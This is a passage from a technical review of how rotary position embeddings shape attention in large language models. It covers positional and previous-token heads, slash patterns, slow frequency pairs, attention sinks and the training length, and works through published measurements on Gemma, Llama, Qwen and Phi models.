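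A head can fall short of the bound and still attend sharply, because attention weights depend on the differences between logits. In the previous-token head, the previous token's smallest logit lead over the current token was 10.6, at a token where the head reached 24% of the bound. That lead gives the previous token about 40,000 times the weight of the current one. In the last-layer diagonal head, the current token's smallest lead over the previous token was 16.3, which gives it more than ten million times the weight. Slow pairs may account for some of the shortfall, since a constant shift in the logits can lower the percentage without changing where the head attends.

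Barbero and colleagues could consistently find positional heads in Gemma 7B by looking for long vectors in the fastest pairs, and they found a diagonal head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B the same way. A pair's speed alone doesn't identify a positional head, because in many heads the fastest pairs produce nearly uniform attention.

In Phi-1, Jonasson found angles of about 1 radian in pair 0, as the construction requires for r = 1. Other pairs have to remove pair 0's false peaks. In the Phi-1 head that Jonasson analysed, several pairs of low to middle frequency together favour the nearest tokens, and pair 12 suppresses the distant ones.

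### Slash patterns

A head that attends to a fixed distance produces a line parallel to the diagonal of the attention map. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this line a slash in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. They average the attention weight that tokens give to the token Δ positions back, over all positions and many prompts. If the average is at least a threshold κ, they call the head slash-dominant at Δ.

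Cheng and colleagues set κ to 0.1 and used 500 prompts cut to 6,000 tokens, leaving out the first four positions to avoid attention sinks. Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B all had heads that point at fixed distances of zero to four, but few that point beyond the nearest distances. For Gemma 7B, they list 39 heads at distance one, six at two, two at three and one at four. They count heads from zero, so their strongest first-layer heads in Gemma, 4 and 7, are probably the ones Barbero and colleagues call 5 and 8.

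Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with random tokens to check whether these heads respond to meaning. Most of the slashes stayed as strong or became stronger. Head 7's average weight on the previous token rose from 0.904 to 0.999, although the average weight for a weaker head in Qwen2.5 fell from 0.114 to 0.049.

Their first condition for a slash is that the queries or keys, before rotation, nearly all point the same way. In Gemma's head 7, a single direction accounts for 89% of the queries' total squared length and 94% of the keys'. For the token vectors that enter the layer, the figure is 34%. Wendler had suggested finding purely positional heads by looking for query and key matrices of rank one, whose outputs all lie along one direction. That search would miss head 7, because its matrices use many directions. Its queries nearly all point the same way, as do its keys, because of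 how the matrices combine with the token vectors.

Wendler's constant component seems to exist in both forms he considered. In the first layer of Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, the token vectors lie roughly on a cone, so they all share a similar component along its axis, and the head's matrices favour that component. Qwen2.5 instead adds a learned constant vector, a bias, to each query and key. *Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) tested how much similarity between queries matters in a diagonal head whose successive queries had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. With RoPE and undisturbed queries, the head produced a clean diagonal. Without RoPE, it kept only a coarse diagonal, because neighbouring tokens resembled each other. With RoPE but disturbed queries, the diagonal became irregular.

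The other condition concerns frequency. Cheng and colleagues divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow thirds, stopped six pairs in one third from rotating, and measured the slash again:

| Head | Attends to | Unchanged | Six fast pairs stopped | Six medium pairs stopped | Six slow pairs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, layer 0, head 7 | previous token | 0.904 | 0.043 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
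| Gemma 7B, layer 0, head 4 | itself | 1.000 | 0.884 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 7B, layer 19, head 13 | previous token | 0.364 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 14, head 26 | previous token | 0.516 | 0.077 | 0.509 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 21, head 15 | previous token | 0.699 | 0.114 | 0.653 | 0.693 |

The strongest previous-token heads depend on their fast-rotating pairs. The diagonal head loses much less when those pairs are altered, which fits the larger leads in Barbero and colleagues' measurements. Head 13 in layer 19 of Gemma loses the same amount whichever third of its pairs is altered, so it doesn't fit the account.

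Cheng and colleagues also prove that training can produce a previous-token head. They state the frequency condition as a requirement that the cosines of the fast and medium pairs add up to a pulse:

$$\sum_s \cos(\theta_s x) \approx \begin{cases} C_1 + C_2 & \text{if } x = 0 \\ C_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here x is the offset from the target distance. The remaining pairs, which carry content, must rotate so slowly that their angles hardly change over the whole context. Under these assumptions, gradient descent on a two-layer attention-only transformer makes the first layer attend almost entirely to the previous token. The second layer uses what the first layer copied to find earlier examples that match the question.

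The proof depends on a heavily simplified model, with the key matrices fixed and the layers trained one after the other. The pulse is also idealised. Cheng and colleagues report that the active frequencies in all three real models give a similar shape, but the peak is rounded because no RoPE pair turns more than 1 radian per token, so every cosine is still at least 0.54 one token away. A real head needs softmax and query and key vectors with large norms to make this peak sharp.

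When Cheng and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.001, they found weak slashes at distances above 500 in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They treat these as further examples of the same mechanism. Du and colleagues think some such slashes are by-products of aliasing, and one of the heads Cheng and colleagues list supports this view. Head 7 in the first layer of Qwen2.5 is listed at distances 1 and 2, and again at 912, 924 to 925 and 936 to 939. These far distances form clusters about 12.5 tokens apart, which is about two full turns of pair 0. The first of them, 912, is 911 tokens beyond distance 1, which is almost exactly 145 turns.

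A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position, where a later head can use it to find what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. Nobody has explained what diagonal heads are for. The residual connection already carries each token's vector forward unchanged, and Barbero and colleagues suggest that diagonal heads may be a training "bug". A diagonal head also applies its own value and output matrices to the vector it copies, but it is unclear why a model would use attention for that. Diagonal heads are common. Cheng and colleagues list 12 of the 16 heads in Gemma 7B's last layer as diagonal, and 18 of the 32 in Llama 3 8B's.

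### Whether attention fades with distance

When Su and colleagues introduced RoPE, they argued that it makes attention weaken as tokens get further apart, and later authors used this to justify raising the base. The fixed-distance construction makes it easy to see when the claim is true. With all queries equal to ψ and the keys turned for distance r, the logit is

$$\text{logit}(p) = \sum_i |\psi_i|^2 \cos\big(\theta_i(p-r)\big)$$

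When r = 0, the query and key vectors start out aligned, and the logit tends to fall with distance as more pairs rotate out of phase. Changing r shifts this curve along the distance axis without changing its shape. A head built for r = 100 has logits that broadly rise over the first hundred tokens, even though its queries and keys are just as constant. The logit therefore tends to fall as the distance moves away from r, which is set by the query-key angles.

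Barbero and colleagues found that the logits fell with distance when they set every entry of the queries and keys to one, but not when they drew the entries independently from a Gaussian distribution. Rotating a standard Gaussian vector gives another standard Gaussian vector, so the logit has mean zero and variance d before scaling at every distance, and its typical size doesn't shrink. They also drew one random query and one random key and repeated them along the whole sequence. This gave no clear decay, which confirms that constant vectors don't produce decay unless the query and key are aligned.

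Queries and keys cluster tightly in many trained heads, so independent Gaussian vectors are no more realistic than vectors of ones. The rising logits of a head aimed at r = 100 are a better objection to the general claim because they don't depend on the vectors being random.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. According to *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024), a head's ability to attend more to similar tokens than to random ones fades with distance. This is compatible with the Gaussian result. Suppose a similar token's key is a copy of the query plus independent noise. Its expected logit follows the curve for aligned vectors, while a random key's expected logit stays at zero. The similar token's advantage therefore shrinks as the pairs rotate, soonest in the fast pairs.

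## What slow rotations carry: content, default attention and distance

Barbero and colleagues' most detailed example of a slow pair carrying content comes from a head in Gemma 7B that detects apostrophes. The pair responds to content only by distinguishing the BOS token from all other tokens. It also lowers the scores of distant tokens, which Jonasson regards as the usual role of a slow pair with long vectors.

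### How a match survives distance

Suppose a query and a key point the same way in one pair, so that φ = 0. At distance p the pair contributes |q||k|cos(θp), which for small angles is about |q||k|(1 − (θp)²/2). The contribution therefore falls slowly at first, by an amount proportional to the square of the angle. In a head of dimension 128 with base 10,000, the slowest pair turns 0.115 radians over 1,000 tokens, which reduces its contribution by 0.7%.

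The contribution of a key that doesn't match changes faster with distance. A key with φ = π/2 contributes |q||k|sin(θp), which starts at zero and at first grows in proportion to the distance. In the same slow pair, it reaches 11.5% of the maximum after 1,000 tokens. If the matching and non-matching keys are equally long and equally far away, they contribute equally after an eighth of a turn, at about 6,800 tokens. Beyond that, the key that didn't match contributes more. With base 500,000, the switch comes at about 320,000 tokens. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* calls such a switch *semantic reversal*, meaning that a change in distance alone reverses which of two keys scores higher for a query.

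This stability also makes a slow pair poor at distinguishing nearby positions, since moving a key by one token changes the pair's contribution by at most about θ|q||k|. A pair has only two coordinates, so alone it can distinguish tokens only coarsely, and a head that matches content finely needs several slow pairs. In Gemma 7B, 28 of a head's 128 pairs turn less than a full circle over the 8,192-token context.

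### The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B

In this head, the token after an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, as in "I'm", and every other token attends to BOS. The scaled logits are about 2 for BOS, about 7 for an apostrophe one token back, and between 0 and −12 for everything else. An apostrophe one token back therefore gets about 150 times the weight of BOS.

Barbero and colleagues looked closely at the slow pair with the longest vectors. They number pairs from 1 and call it pair 119, so it is pair 118 when counting starts at 0. Its frequency is about 0.0002, and it turns roughly a quarter of a circle over the whole context. In this pair, all tokens other than BOS have nearly the same query and nearly the same key:

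| Vector in the slow pair | Coordinates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Query of an ordinary token | (−4.1, 11.3) | 12.0 |
| Key of an ordinary token | (11.2, −3.5) | 11.7 |
| Key of BOS | (−2.5, 1.3) | 2.8 |

The dot products before rotation are

$$\begin{aligned}
q\cdot k_{\text{ordinary}} &= (-4.1)(11.2) + (11.3)(-3.5) = -45.9 - 39.6 = -85.5\\
q\cdot k_{\text{BOS}} &= (-4.1)(-2.5) + (11.3)(1.3) = 10.2 + 14.7 = 24.9
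\end{aligned}$$

The head has dimension 256, so these numbers are divided by √256 = 16, which gives −5.3 and +1.6. The difference of 6.9 alone would give BOS about a thousand times the weight of an ordinary token.

The slow pair contributes the same −5.3 to an apostrophe's logit as to any other ordinary token's, so the rest of the head must contribute about 12 for the logit to reach 7. Barbero and colleagues attribute this to the fastest pairs, which are visibly active in the head's keys, but they didn't delete those pairs to check. Subtracting the slow pair's contribution from the logits leaves about 12 for the apostrophe, about 0.4 for BOS, and between −7 and 5 for the other tokens. This suggests that without the slow pair, the head would still attend to apostrophes, but when there were none, some ordinary tokens would have higher logits than BOS.

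So the slow pair provides the default attention, and the search for the apostrophe happens mostly in other pairs. If the fast pairs carry out that search, they respond to the token's identity as well as its position. The geometry allows this, because a fast pair can match content well if the match only has to work at one distance.

### Why one rotating pair cannot match content at every distance

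Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotating pair can't attend reliably to a chosen token in sequences of unlimited length. The proof relies on two facts. A token can get more than half the attention only if it has the highest logit. The rotation also never returns exactly to its starting angle, so it eventually comes arbitrarily close to every angle.

Suppose the head attends to its target. If the target's logit is zero or negative, all the other logits must be negative. We can then move one of the other tokens to a position where its logit is positive, and so higher than the target's. If the target's logit is positive, we can first move the target to a position where its logit is negative. Either another token's logit is now at least as high, or we can make one positive with a second move. In both cases the target ends up with at most half the attention. A NoPE head doesn't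 have this problem, because moving a token doesn't change its logit.

The theorem gives no length at which the failure occurs, but the published vectors for the apostrophe head allow an estimate. The table shows the slow pair's scaled contribution, assuming that queries and keys stay the same in longer texts.

| Distance | Ordinary key | BOS key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | −8.8 | 2.1 |
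| 8,192 (end of the context) | −6.4 | 1.3 |
| 12,000 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| 16,000 | 6.3 | −1.7 |
| 20,000 | 8.8 | −2.1 |

Within Gemma 7B's context length, the pair favours BOS over ordinary tokens by a wide margin. Barbero and colleagues expected this mechanism to break in long enough sequences. The estimate puts the break at about 12,000 tokens, roughly one and a half times the context length, where the pair starts to favour ordinary tokens near the beginning of the text over BOS. By 16,000 tokens it favours them strongly.

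*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* extends the theory to real heads, which have many pairs, and doesn't require the pairs to have equal lengths. Over a long context, the fast pairs' total contribution behaves like random noise with a mean near zero and a variance of about half the sum of their squared amplitudes. Suppose the slow pairs give one key a steady lead of D over another, and let U be the square root of the sum of the fast pairs' squared amplitudes for the difference between the two keys. The noise reverses the preference at about 8% of distances if D equals U, and at 0.2% if D is twice U.

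A longer context makes this worse, because more of the pairs turn often enough to count as noise. Using fewer fast pairs would help, but the head would then respond too weakly to a one-token shift. Under certain conditions, the paper proves that beyond some context length, a comparison between two keys must have one problem or the other. Tests in 49 task settings suggest that reasoning tasks are affected mainly by reversals, and retrieval tasks mainly by weak sensitivity to position. The retrieval result counts against the view that retrieval is pure content matching.

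### Very large values in slow coordinates

The apostrophe head is a single case, but Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested the importance of long slow vectors across whole models in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. They measured the size of each query and key coordinate over all the tokens in a text, and called a coordinate *massive* if its size was more than five times the average for its head. Massive values clustered in the slow pairs of queries and keys, often at similar coordinates in different heads, but value vectors had no such pattern.

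To find out what these coordinates do, they replaced the largest coordinate of each query and key with the mean. They did this only while the model was reading the prompt, because doing it during generation too would have damaged its basic ability to produce text. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after the replacement.

| Task | Answer comes from | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
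|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | prompt | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Six-digit key hidden in a short prompt | prompt | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | prompt | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Which country a city is in | stored knowledge | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Questions about art | stored knowledge | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

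Replacing the massive values made scores collapse on tasks that depend on the prompt, but scores fell much less on tasks that depend on stored knowledge. Replacing the smallest coordinates instead changed scores by less than three points. In Llama 3 8B, results were similar whether the replacement was the mean, zero or the minimum. Jin and colleagues conclude that massive values in slow pairs carry meaning rather than position, and that models need them to understand what is in the prompt.

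The experiment doesn't fully support the first half of that conclusion. Replacing a very small coordinate with the mean hardly changes a vector, so the control shows only that a large disturbance does more harm than a small one. A fairer control would disturb the fast pairs by the same amount.

The scores also exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of task. A film review is either positive or negative, so guessing would score about 50%, and a score of 2% means the model was no longer giving usable answers. Llama 3 8B's output on these reviews became highly repetitive. The city questions also have two possible answers, so Gemma 2 lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing when its score fell from 99.7% to 76.4%.

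The result of another of their experiments is harder to attribute to general damage. They told the models that geography had changed and that New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B did no better than guessing on such questions before the disruption, and clearly better than guessing after it. The models could still read the question and recall the fact, but the false statement influenced them less.

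This is good evidence that long slow vectors matter for using the prompt, but it doesn't establish that they match content. They might instead maintain default attention to BOS, as in the head that attends to apostrophes. If the largest coordinate of the ordinary query and the ordinary key in that head's slow pair becomes zero, the pair contributes nothing for ordinary keys and about 0.6 for BOS, so the pair's advantage for BOS drops from a factor of about a thousand to about two. A model whose heads had all lost their default in this way would mix in information from many irrelevant tokens and would probably do badly on tasks that require careful reading, even if its slow pairs had never matched words by meaning.

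### Offset features

Jonasson explains long slow vectors differently, as *offset features*. An offset feature is a pair whose contribution, calculated from the mean query and mean key, stays below its starting value at every distance up to the context length p_max. Such a pair makes distant tokens score lower than near ones, as pair 12 does in the Phi-1 head described earlier.

Two bounds follow from the definition. The contribution is |q||k|cos(φ − θp), and its slope at distance zero is |q||k|θ sin φ. For the contribution to fall at first, sin φ must be negative, so φ lies between π and 2π. The contribution then drops, reaches a minimum and climbs back. It returns to its starting value when φ − θp has decreased to 2π − φ, which has the same cosine as φ:

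$$\varphi - \theta p = 2\pi - \varphi \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta p = 2\varphi - 2\pi$$

This must not happen within the context, so θp_max has to be less than 2φ − 2π. Rearranging gives the lower bound on the angle mentioned earlier:

$$\varphi > \pi + \frac{\theta\, p_{\max}}{2}$$

Since φ is less than 2π, θp_max must be too. The frequency therefore has an upper bound, θ < 2π/p_max, so the pair can't complete a turn within the context.

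Over Phi-1's 2,048-token context, pair 10 turns slightly more than a full circle and pair 11 a little over half of one. The largest mean key lengths rise sharply between these two pairs, as the frequency bound predicts. Jonasson also checked both bounds in three models by counting the pairs, over all heads and layers, in which the mean key had a length of at least 9:

| Model | Pairs below the frequency bound | Long keys found | Below the frequency bound | Also above the angle bound | Above it or within 0.1 radian |
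|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 252 | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 730 | 100% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 464 | 100% | 68% | 94% |

The DeepSeek count includes each shared key 16 times, once for each query head. If the angles were random, only about a third of the slow pairs would be above the angle bound, so the agreement is well beyond chance. Many of the exceptions are just below the bound. These pairs return to their starting values shortly before the end of the context, so they still lower scores at most distances.

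Neither Barbero and colleagues nor Jonasson compared their accounts on the same head, but the published vectors for the apostrophe head allow the comparison. The ordinary query points at 110 degrees and the ordinary key at 343 degrees, so φ is 233 degrees, or 4.06 radians. The pair's frequency is 0.000205, so it turns 1.68 radians over 8,192 tokens, which puts the lower bound on φ for an offset feature at π + 0.84 = 3.98 radians. φ is just above this bound, so the pair narrowly qualifies as an offset feature. Its contribution would return to its starting value at about 8,960 tokens, shortly after the end of the context.

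The result depends on whether Barbero and colleagues listed the two coordinates in the order RoPE rotates them. In the opposite order, φ would be 2.22 radians and ordinary keys would overtake BOS at about 3,300 tokens, which would be strange for a model with a context of 8,192.

So the best-known example of a slow "semantic" pair is also an offset feature. However, an angle close to Jonasson's bound doesn't prove that the pair is there to penalise distance. The bound would also be the best angle if training only had to keep every ordinary key's score low at any distance, so that BOS would win by default. Over the context, φ − θp falls from φ to φ − θp_max. The highest cosine over this range is lowest when the range is centred on π, which means φ = π + θp_max/2.

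A pair that suppresses ordinary keys as evenly as possible would therefore have an angle at the bound, and Jonasson reports that the long vectors cluster around it. Angles far above the bound would be better evidence for a distance penalty, because the contribution would then keep falling over most or all of the context.

### How attention sinks escape the penalty

If a slow pair lowers the score of every ordinary token, a token can become an attention sink by avoiding the reduction. In the Phi-1 head, the two sinks avoid it in pair 12, where their keys point roughly the same way as the mean query and the other keys point away from it.

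For a sink's contribution to stay positive at every distance, φ − θp must stay between −π/2 and π/2. The sink's own angle therefore has to satisfy

$$\theta\,p_{\max} - \frac{\pi}{2} < \varphi_{\text{sink}} < \frac{\pi}{2}$$

This is possible only if the pair turns less than half a circle over the context. The best position for the sink's key is θp_max/2 ahead of the query, so that the two align halfway along the context. In Gemma's apostrophe head, that angle would be 0.84 radians, and the BOS key's actual angle is 0.74.

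Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs*, instead emphasise the length of the sink's key. They found that in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B, a head's keys and queries form tight clusters that generally lie on opposite sides of the origin, so the average dot product between a query and a key is negative. The first token's key is unusually short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero. This is higher than the negative average, so the first token gets the most attention unless another key matches the query especially well.

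Both explanations apply to the apostrophe head. In the slow pair, the BOS key is less than a quarter as long as an ordinary key, and it also points towards the query. If the BOS key had zero length, BOS would still be ahead by 5.3. Its alignment with the query adds another 1.6, so about three quarters of the advantage comes from avoiding the penalty. The sink keys in Phi-1 also lie close to the origin.

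Wertheimer and colleagues also found that, as texts got longer, rotation turned the clusters of keys and queries further apart up to the training length. Their alignment began to rise again only beyond that length, which is 2,000 tokens for OLMo and 8,000 for Llama 3 and Gemma. An offset feature follows the same pattern, falling throughout the context, though this measurement covers whole heads rather than single pairs.

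In Llama 3, the share of attention going to the sink was stable up to 8,000 tokens and then fell towards zero. Without the rotation, it stayed roughly constant. The apostrophe head, which loses its default at about 12,000 tokens, would be an example of the same failure in a single pair.

Slow pairs may carry out this default without being the reason models have sinks. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position and counted the heads that still put more than 30% of their attention on that token. In texts without a BOS token, the share of heads barely changed in Llama-2-7B (from 93.1% to 92.7%) and fell slightly in Qwen2-7B (from 81.7% to 79.3%). None of the five models they tested showed a large drop.

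Their texts were only 64 tokens long, however. In Llama-2-7B, a pair that doesn't complete a turn within the 4,096-token context rotates by less than 6 degrees over 64 tokens, so the change of position had almost no effect on the slow pairs. The experiment shows that the sink doesn't depend on the first position's exact rotation in the fast pairs, but the sink could still come mostly from the slow pairs.

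The first token seems to be different because the causal mask forces it to attend only to itself. When Kiya and colleagues forced the sixteenth token to do the same in every layer, it became a sink too. The share of heads with strong attention to it rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama-2-7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, with a weaker effect in Mistral 7B. They think such a token becomes a sink because its attention output contains only its own value vector instead of a mixture. On this account, the early layers make the token's vector distinctive, and the query and key matrices of later heads can turn that difference into an unusual key in a slow pair.

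The identity of the token also matters. When BOS was moved to the sixteenth position, 76% of the heads in Llama-2-7B attended strongly to it there, and 92% still attended strongly to the token that was now first. Attention to a sink is therefore hard to classify as either content or position. The head matches content in the token's vector, but that content partly encodes the fact that the token came first.

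### Whether slow means semantic

Wu and colleagues object that a slow pair still responds to distance. They measure how well a pair separates distance p from distance zero by its positional contrast, 1 − cos(θp), which ranges from 0 to 2. The contrast rises until the pair has made half a turn, at distance π/θ. They call this distance the pair's field. A slow pair has a wide field and poor resolution, so it distinguishes near from far well but one token back from two poorly.

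The apostrophe head supports them. Its slow pair has a field of about 15,300 tokens and reaches a contrast of 1.1 at the end of the context. Two ordinary tokens have the same key in this pair, so a head that ignored position would treat them alike. But if one is next to the query and the other is 1,000 tokens back, the pair lowers the distant token's weight to about 27% of the near one's. At about 4,500 tokens back, it lowers the weight to 3%. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that Gemma 7B's attention depends on rotation in many long, slow pairs.

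One defense of the content reading is that the contrast between content and position leaves out the tokens. In Wu and colleagues' formula for a dimension pair's contribution, both coefficients depend on the query and the key. The tokens determine whether there is a match, which then fades with distance at a rate set by the frequency. A pair can therefore carry both content and position, and evidence for one isn't evidence against the other.

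The size of the effect varies greatly between pairs. In Llama 3, the slowest pair has a contrast of only 0.05 even at 131,072 tokens, so for most purposes it doesn't rotate. Barbero and colleagues also found that small models trained with the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated did no worse.

Wu and colleagues' theory does not explain why training would put long vectors in a pair that hardly turns. In the theory, a frequency's value depends only on its positional contrast, so the fastest pair whose field covers the relevant distances is always the best. Content matching does explain the long vectors, and so does default attention that has to hold at every distance.

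These replies show that slow pairs could match content, but the two slow pairs that researchers have examined most closely do very little of it. In Gemma's apostrophe head, every token except BOS has nearly the same key. In the Phi-1 head, only the two sinks get a positive contribution. A pair that treats nearly all words alike can't help a head find a particular name or number. Finding one depends on the differences between individual keys, which can be small compared with the part that all keys share. In Llama 3 8B, Wertheimer and colleagues found that a single direction accounts for more than three quarters of the keys' and queries' total squared length on average. Maps of vector length, which first suggested that slow pairs are semantic, therefore mostly show the shared part. Matching between particular words depends on the remainder, so long vectors in a pair are not evidence that the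 pair does this matching.

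## What decides where the strongly used band lies

The pairs with the longest vectors rotate slowly, but they are usually not the slowest in the head. In Llama 3 8B, whose heads have 64 pairs, the pair with the longest keys is number 43 on average, and 20 pairs are slower. The slowest pair would best keep a score steady at every distance, so something else favours an intermediate frequency. One explanation is the length of the training sequences, and another is the distances over which the training text has structure.

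### The pair that varies most over the training window

Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, ask which frequency gives the most position-dependent variation when the lengths of the vectors are limited. They draw a position m uniformly between 0 and the training length L and calculate the variance of cos(θm). Let x = θL, the angle in radians through which the pair turns over the whole training length. Integrating over m gives

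$$\mathbb{E}[\cos\theta m] = \frac{\sin x}{x}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\cos^2\theta m] = \frac12 + \frac{\sin 2x}{4x}$$

and the variance is the second of these minus the square of the first:

$$V(x) = \frac12 + \frac{\sin 2x}{4x} - \Big(\frac{\sin x}{x}\Big)^2$$

V is close to zero for a very slow pair, whose cosine hardly moves from 1, and close to 1/2 for a very fast pair, whose cosine goes through many cycles. V is slightly higher than 1/2 for a pair that makes a little over half a turn, because its cosine stays near 1 at the start of the window and near −1 towards the end. The maximum is V ≈ 0.540 at x ≈ 3.657, or 0.58 of a turn.

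Setting the frequency b^(−2j/d) equal to 3.657/L and solving for j gives the predicted pair number:

$$j^{*} = \frac d2 \log_b\!\Big(\frac{L}{3.657}\Big)$$

Llama-2-7B has 64 pairs, a base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096. The logarithm of 1,120 to base 10,000 is 0.762, and 64 × 0.762 is 48.8, so the formula puts the band at pair 49.

A head's query-key angle can vary, so the head isn't limited to a plain cosine. In an appendix, Oka and colleagues allow any mixture of cosine and sine with a fixed total size. The largest variance such a mixture can have is 1/2 − sin x/(2x), which peaks where tan x = x, at x ≈ 4.493. This moves the prediction for Llama-2 to pair 47.

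Both versions explain the weak use of very slow pairs better than the weak use of fast pairs. Every fast pair has a variance of about 0.5, so the optimal pair's variance is only 8% higher with the plain cosine and 22% higher with the best mixture. In many trained heads, vectors in the band are longer than those in the faster pairs by a much larger margin.

### Predicted and observed bands

To locate the band in a trained model, Oka and colleagues found the pair with the longest key at each token, took the most common pair for each head, and averaged these pair numbers over all heads and layers. The last column of the table gives this average as an angle, which should be 3.66 radians according to the formula.

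| Model | Training length | Base | Predicted pair | Observed mean | Turn over training length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 8,192 | 10,000 | 107 | 116.7 | 1.85 radians |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 10,000 | 49 | 53.5 | 1.85 radians |
| Qwen3-8B | 40,960 | 1,000,000 | 43 | 51.0 | 0.67 radians |
| Llama 3 8B | 8,192 | 500,000 | 38 | 43.4 | 1.11 radians |
| Phi-3 Small | 8,192 | 1,000,000 | 36 | 36.7 | 2.99 radians |

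The formula ranks the models correctly, and Oka and colleagues note that the observed pair number is about 1.1 times the predicted one. Frequency falls exponentially with pair number, so the relative error in frequency is larger. The observed frequency is half the predicted one in Llama-2 and Gemma, and less than a fifth of it in Qwen3. In all five models, the observed pair is slower than the formula predicts.

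Qwen3's training history may explain why the formula's prediction for it is so far off. Its developers trained it on sequences of 4,096 tokens with base 10,000, and raised the length to 32,768 and the base to 1,000,000 only in the last stage of pretraining. With the earlier settings, the formula gives pair 49, much closer to the observed 51.

This explanation holds only if the band forms early and keeps its pair number, and Oka and colleagues have evidence for both. They trained a small model for 205 epochs, with length 512 and base 10,000. It had no band after the first epoch but a clear one by the sixth, which stayed in place until the end. The band also stayed close to its pair number when developers extended a model's context. Its mean pair number went from 53.5 to 51.9 in a version of Llama-2 extended to 64,000 tokens, from 43.4 to 40.5 between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and from 36.7 to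 39.3 in Phi-3.

However, the extended models don't prove that the band is fixed. The Llama-2 extension used YaRN, which slows down the slower pairs. If a pair makes less than one turn over the original window, YaRN divides its frequency by the factor by which the context grows. The product θL stays the same, so the formula predicts the same pair number for the longer context. The band would therefore be at the same pairs whether or not it had adapted to the new length.

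Oka and colleagues also trained a grid of small models on Wikipedia articles, with three training lengths and four bases. Each model had 16 layers and 64 pairs per head. Each cell below has the formula's prediction followed by the observed mean.

| Training length | Base equal to length | Base 10,000 | Base 500,000 | Base 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 51, 60.5 | 34, 30.1 | 24, 17.0 | 23, 15.4 |
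| 1,024 | 52, 60.3 | 39, 46.1 | 27, 18.3 | 26, 11.1 |
| 2,048 | 53, 60.5 | 44, 52.1 | 31, 16.6 | 29, 11.6 |

A higher base moves the band to a lower pair number at every length, as the formula predicts. Length has a much less regular effect. At base 10,000 the band moves in the predicted direction but too far. Doubling the length from 512 to 1,024 should halve the frequency, but the observed mean fell by a factor of ten. At base 500,000 the mean hardly changes with length, and at 1,000,000 it is lower for the two longer lengths than for the shortest.

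Oka and colleagues checked their formula only against the column where the base equals the training length. They list the predicted pair there as 59, which would be an excellent match, but the formula gives 51 to 53.

Averaging over heads may explain some of these misses. Like the effective frequency, the mean can fall on a pair that no head uses strongly. The mean of 11.6 at base 1,000,000 corresponds to a period of 77 tokens, far too short for a pair adapted to a window of 2,048. Oka and colleagues' maps of individual heads show the band moving to slower pairs as the training length increases.

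In a more controlled test, Shi and colleagues trained three 380-million-parameter models with 32 pairs per head, differing only in base and training length. They located the band with RFIS and RPD, the scores based on deleting a pair or stopping its rotation.

| Training length | Base | Predicted, x = 3.657 | Predicted, x = 4.493 | Observed pair | Period in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10,000 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 21–22 | 2,650–3,530 |
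| 2,048 | 1,000,000 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 14–15 | 2,650–4,080 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 24.4 | 23.7 | near 24 | 6,280 |

Raising the base a hundredfold moved the band by seven pairs but left its period almost unchanged. Doubling the training length roughly doubled the period. These results are the best evidence that training determines the band's period, and that the base then determines which pair has that period.

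We can't tell from these models which value of x is right. With 32 pairs, each pair rotates 33% faster than the next at base 10,000 and 54% faster at base 1,000,000, so both versions of the formula give a position within one pair of the observed band.

All three models normalise their queries and keys before attention. When Shi and colleagues trained models without this step, the band moved to about pair 23 at base 10,000 and pairs 15–16 at base 1,000,000. At base 10,000, the band's frequency fell by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8, so the lack of normalisation could account for much of the factor of two in Llama-2 and Gemma. It can't explain Qwen3, which normalises its queries and keys.

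The different measures don't explain why the prediction is wrong for Gemma either. Measured by RPD, Gemma's strongest position-dependent pairs are also at about 110 to 120, which rotate more slowly than pair 104, the one Shi and colleagues predict. They suggest the lack of normalisation or some undocumented feature of Gemma's training as possible causes.

### The pair that suits the text

Wu and colleagues start from the training data instead. Suppose that the information relevant to a prediction is spread over earlier tokens according to a probability distribution P(r), where r is the distance back, and that nothing beyond distance W is relevant. They score a frequency by its average positional contrast over these distances:

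$$U(\theta) = \int_0^W \big(1-\cos\theta r\big)\,dP(r)$$

They also require the pair's field, the half turn over which contrast keeps rising with distance, to cover all the relevant distances. This means that θW can be at most π. Below that limit, the derivative of the score is

$$U'(\theta) = \int_0^W r\sin(\theta r)\,dP(r)$$

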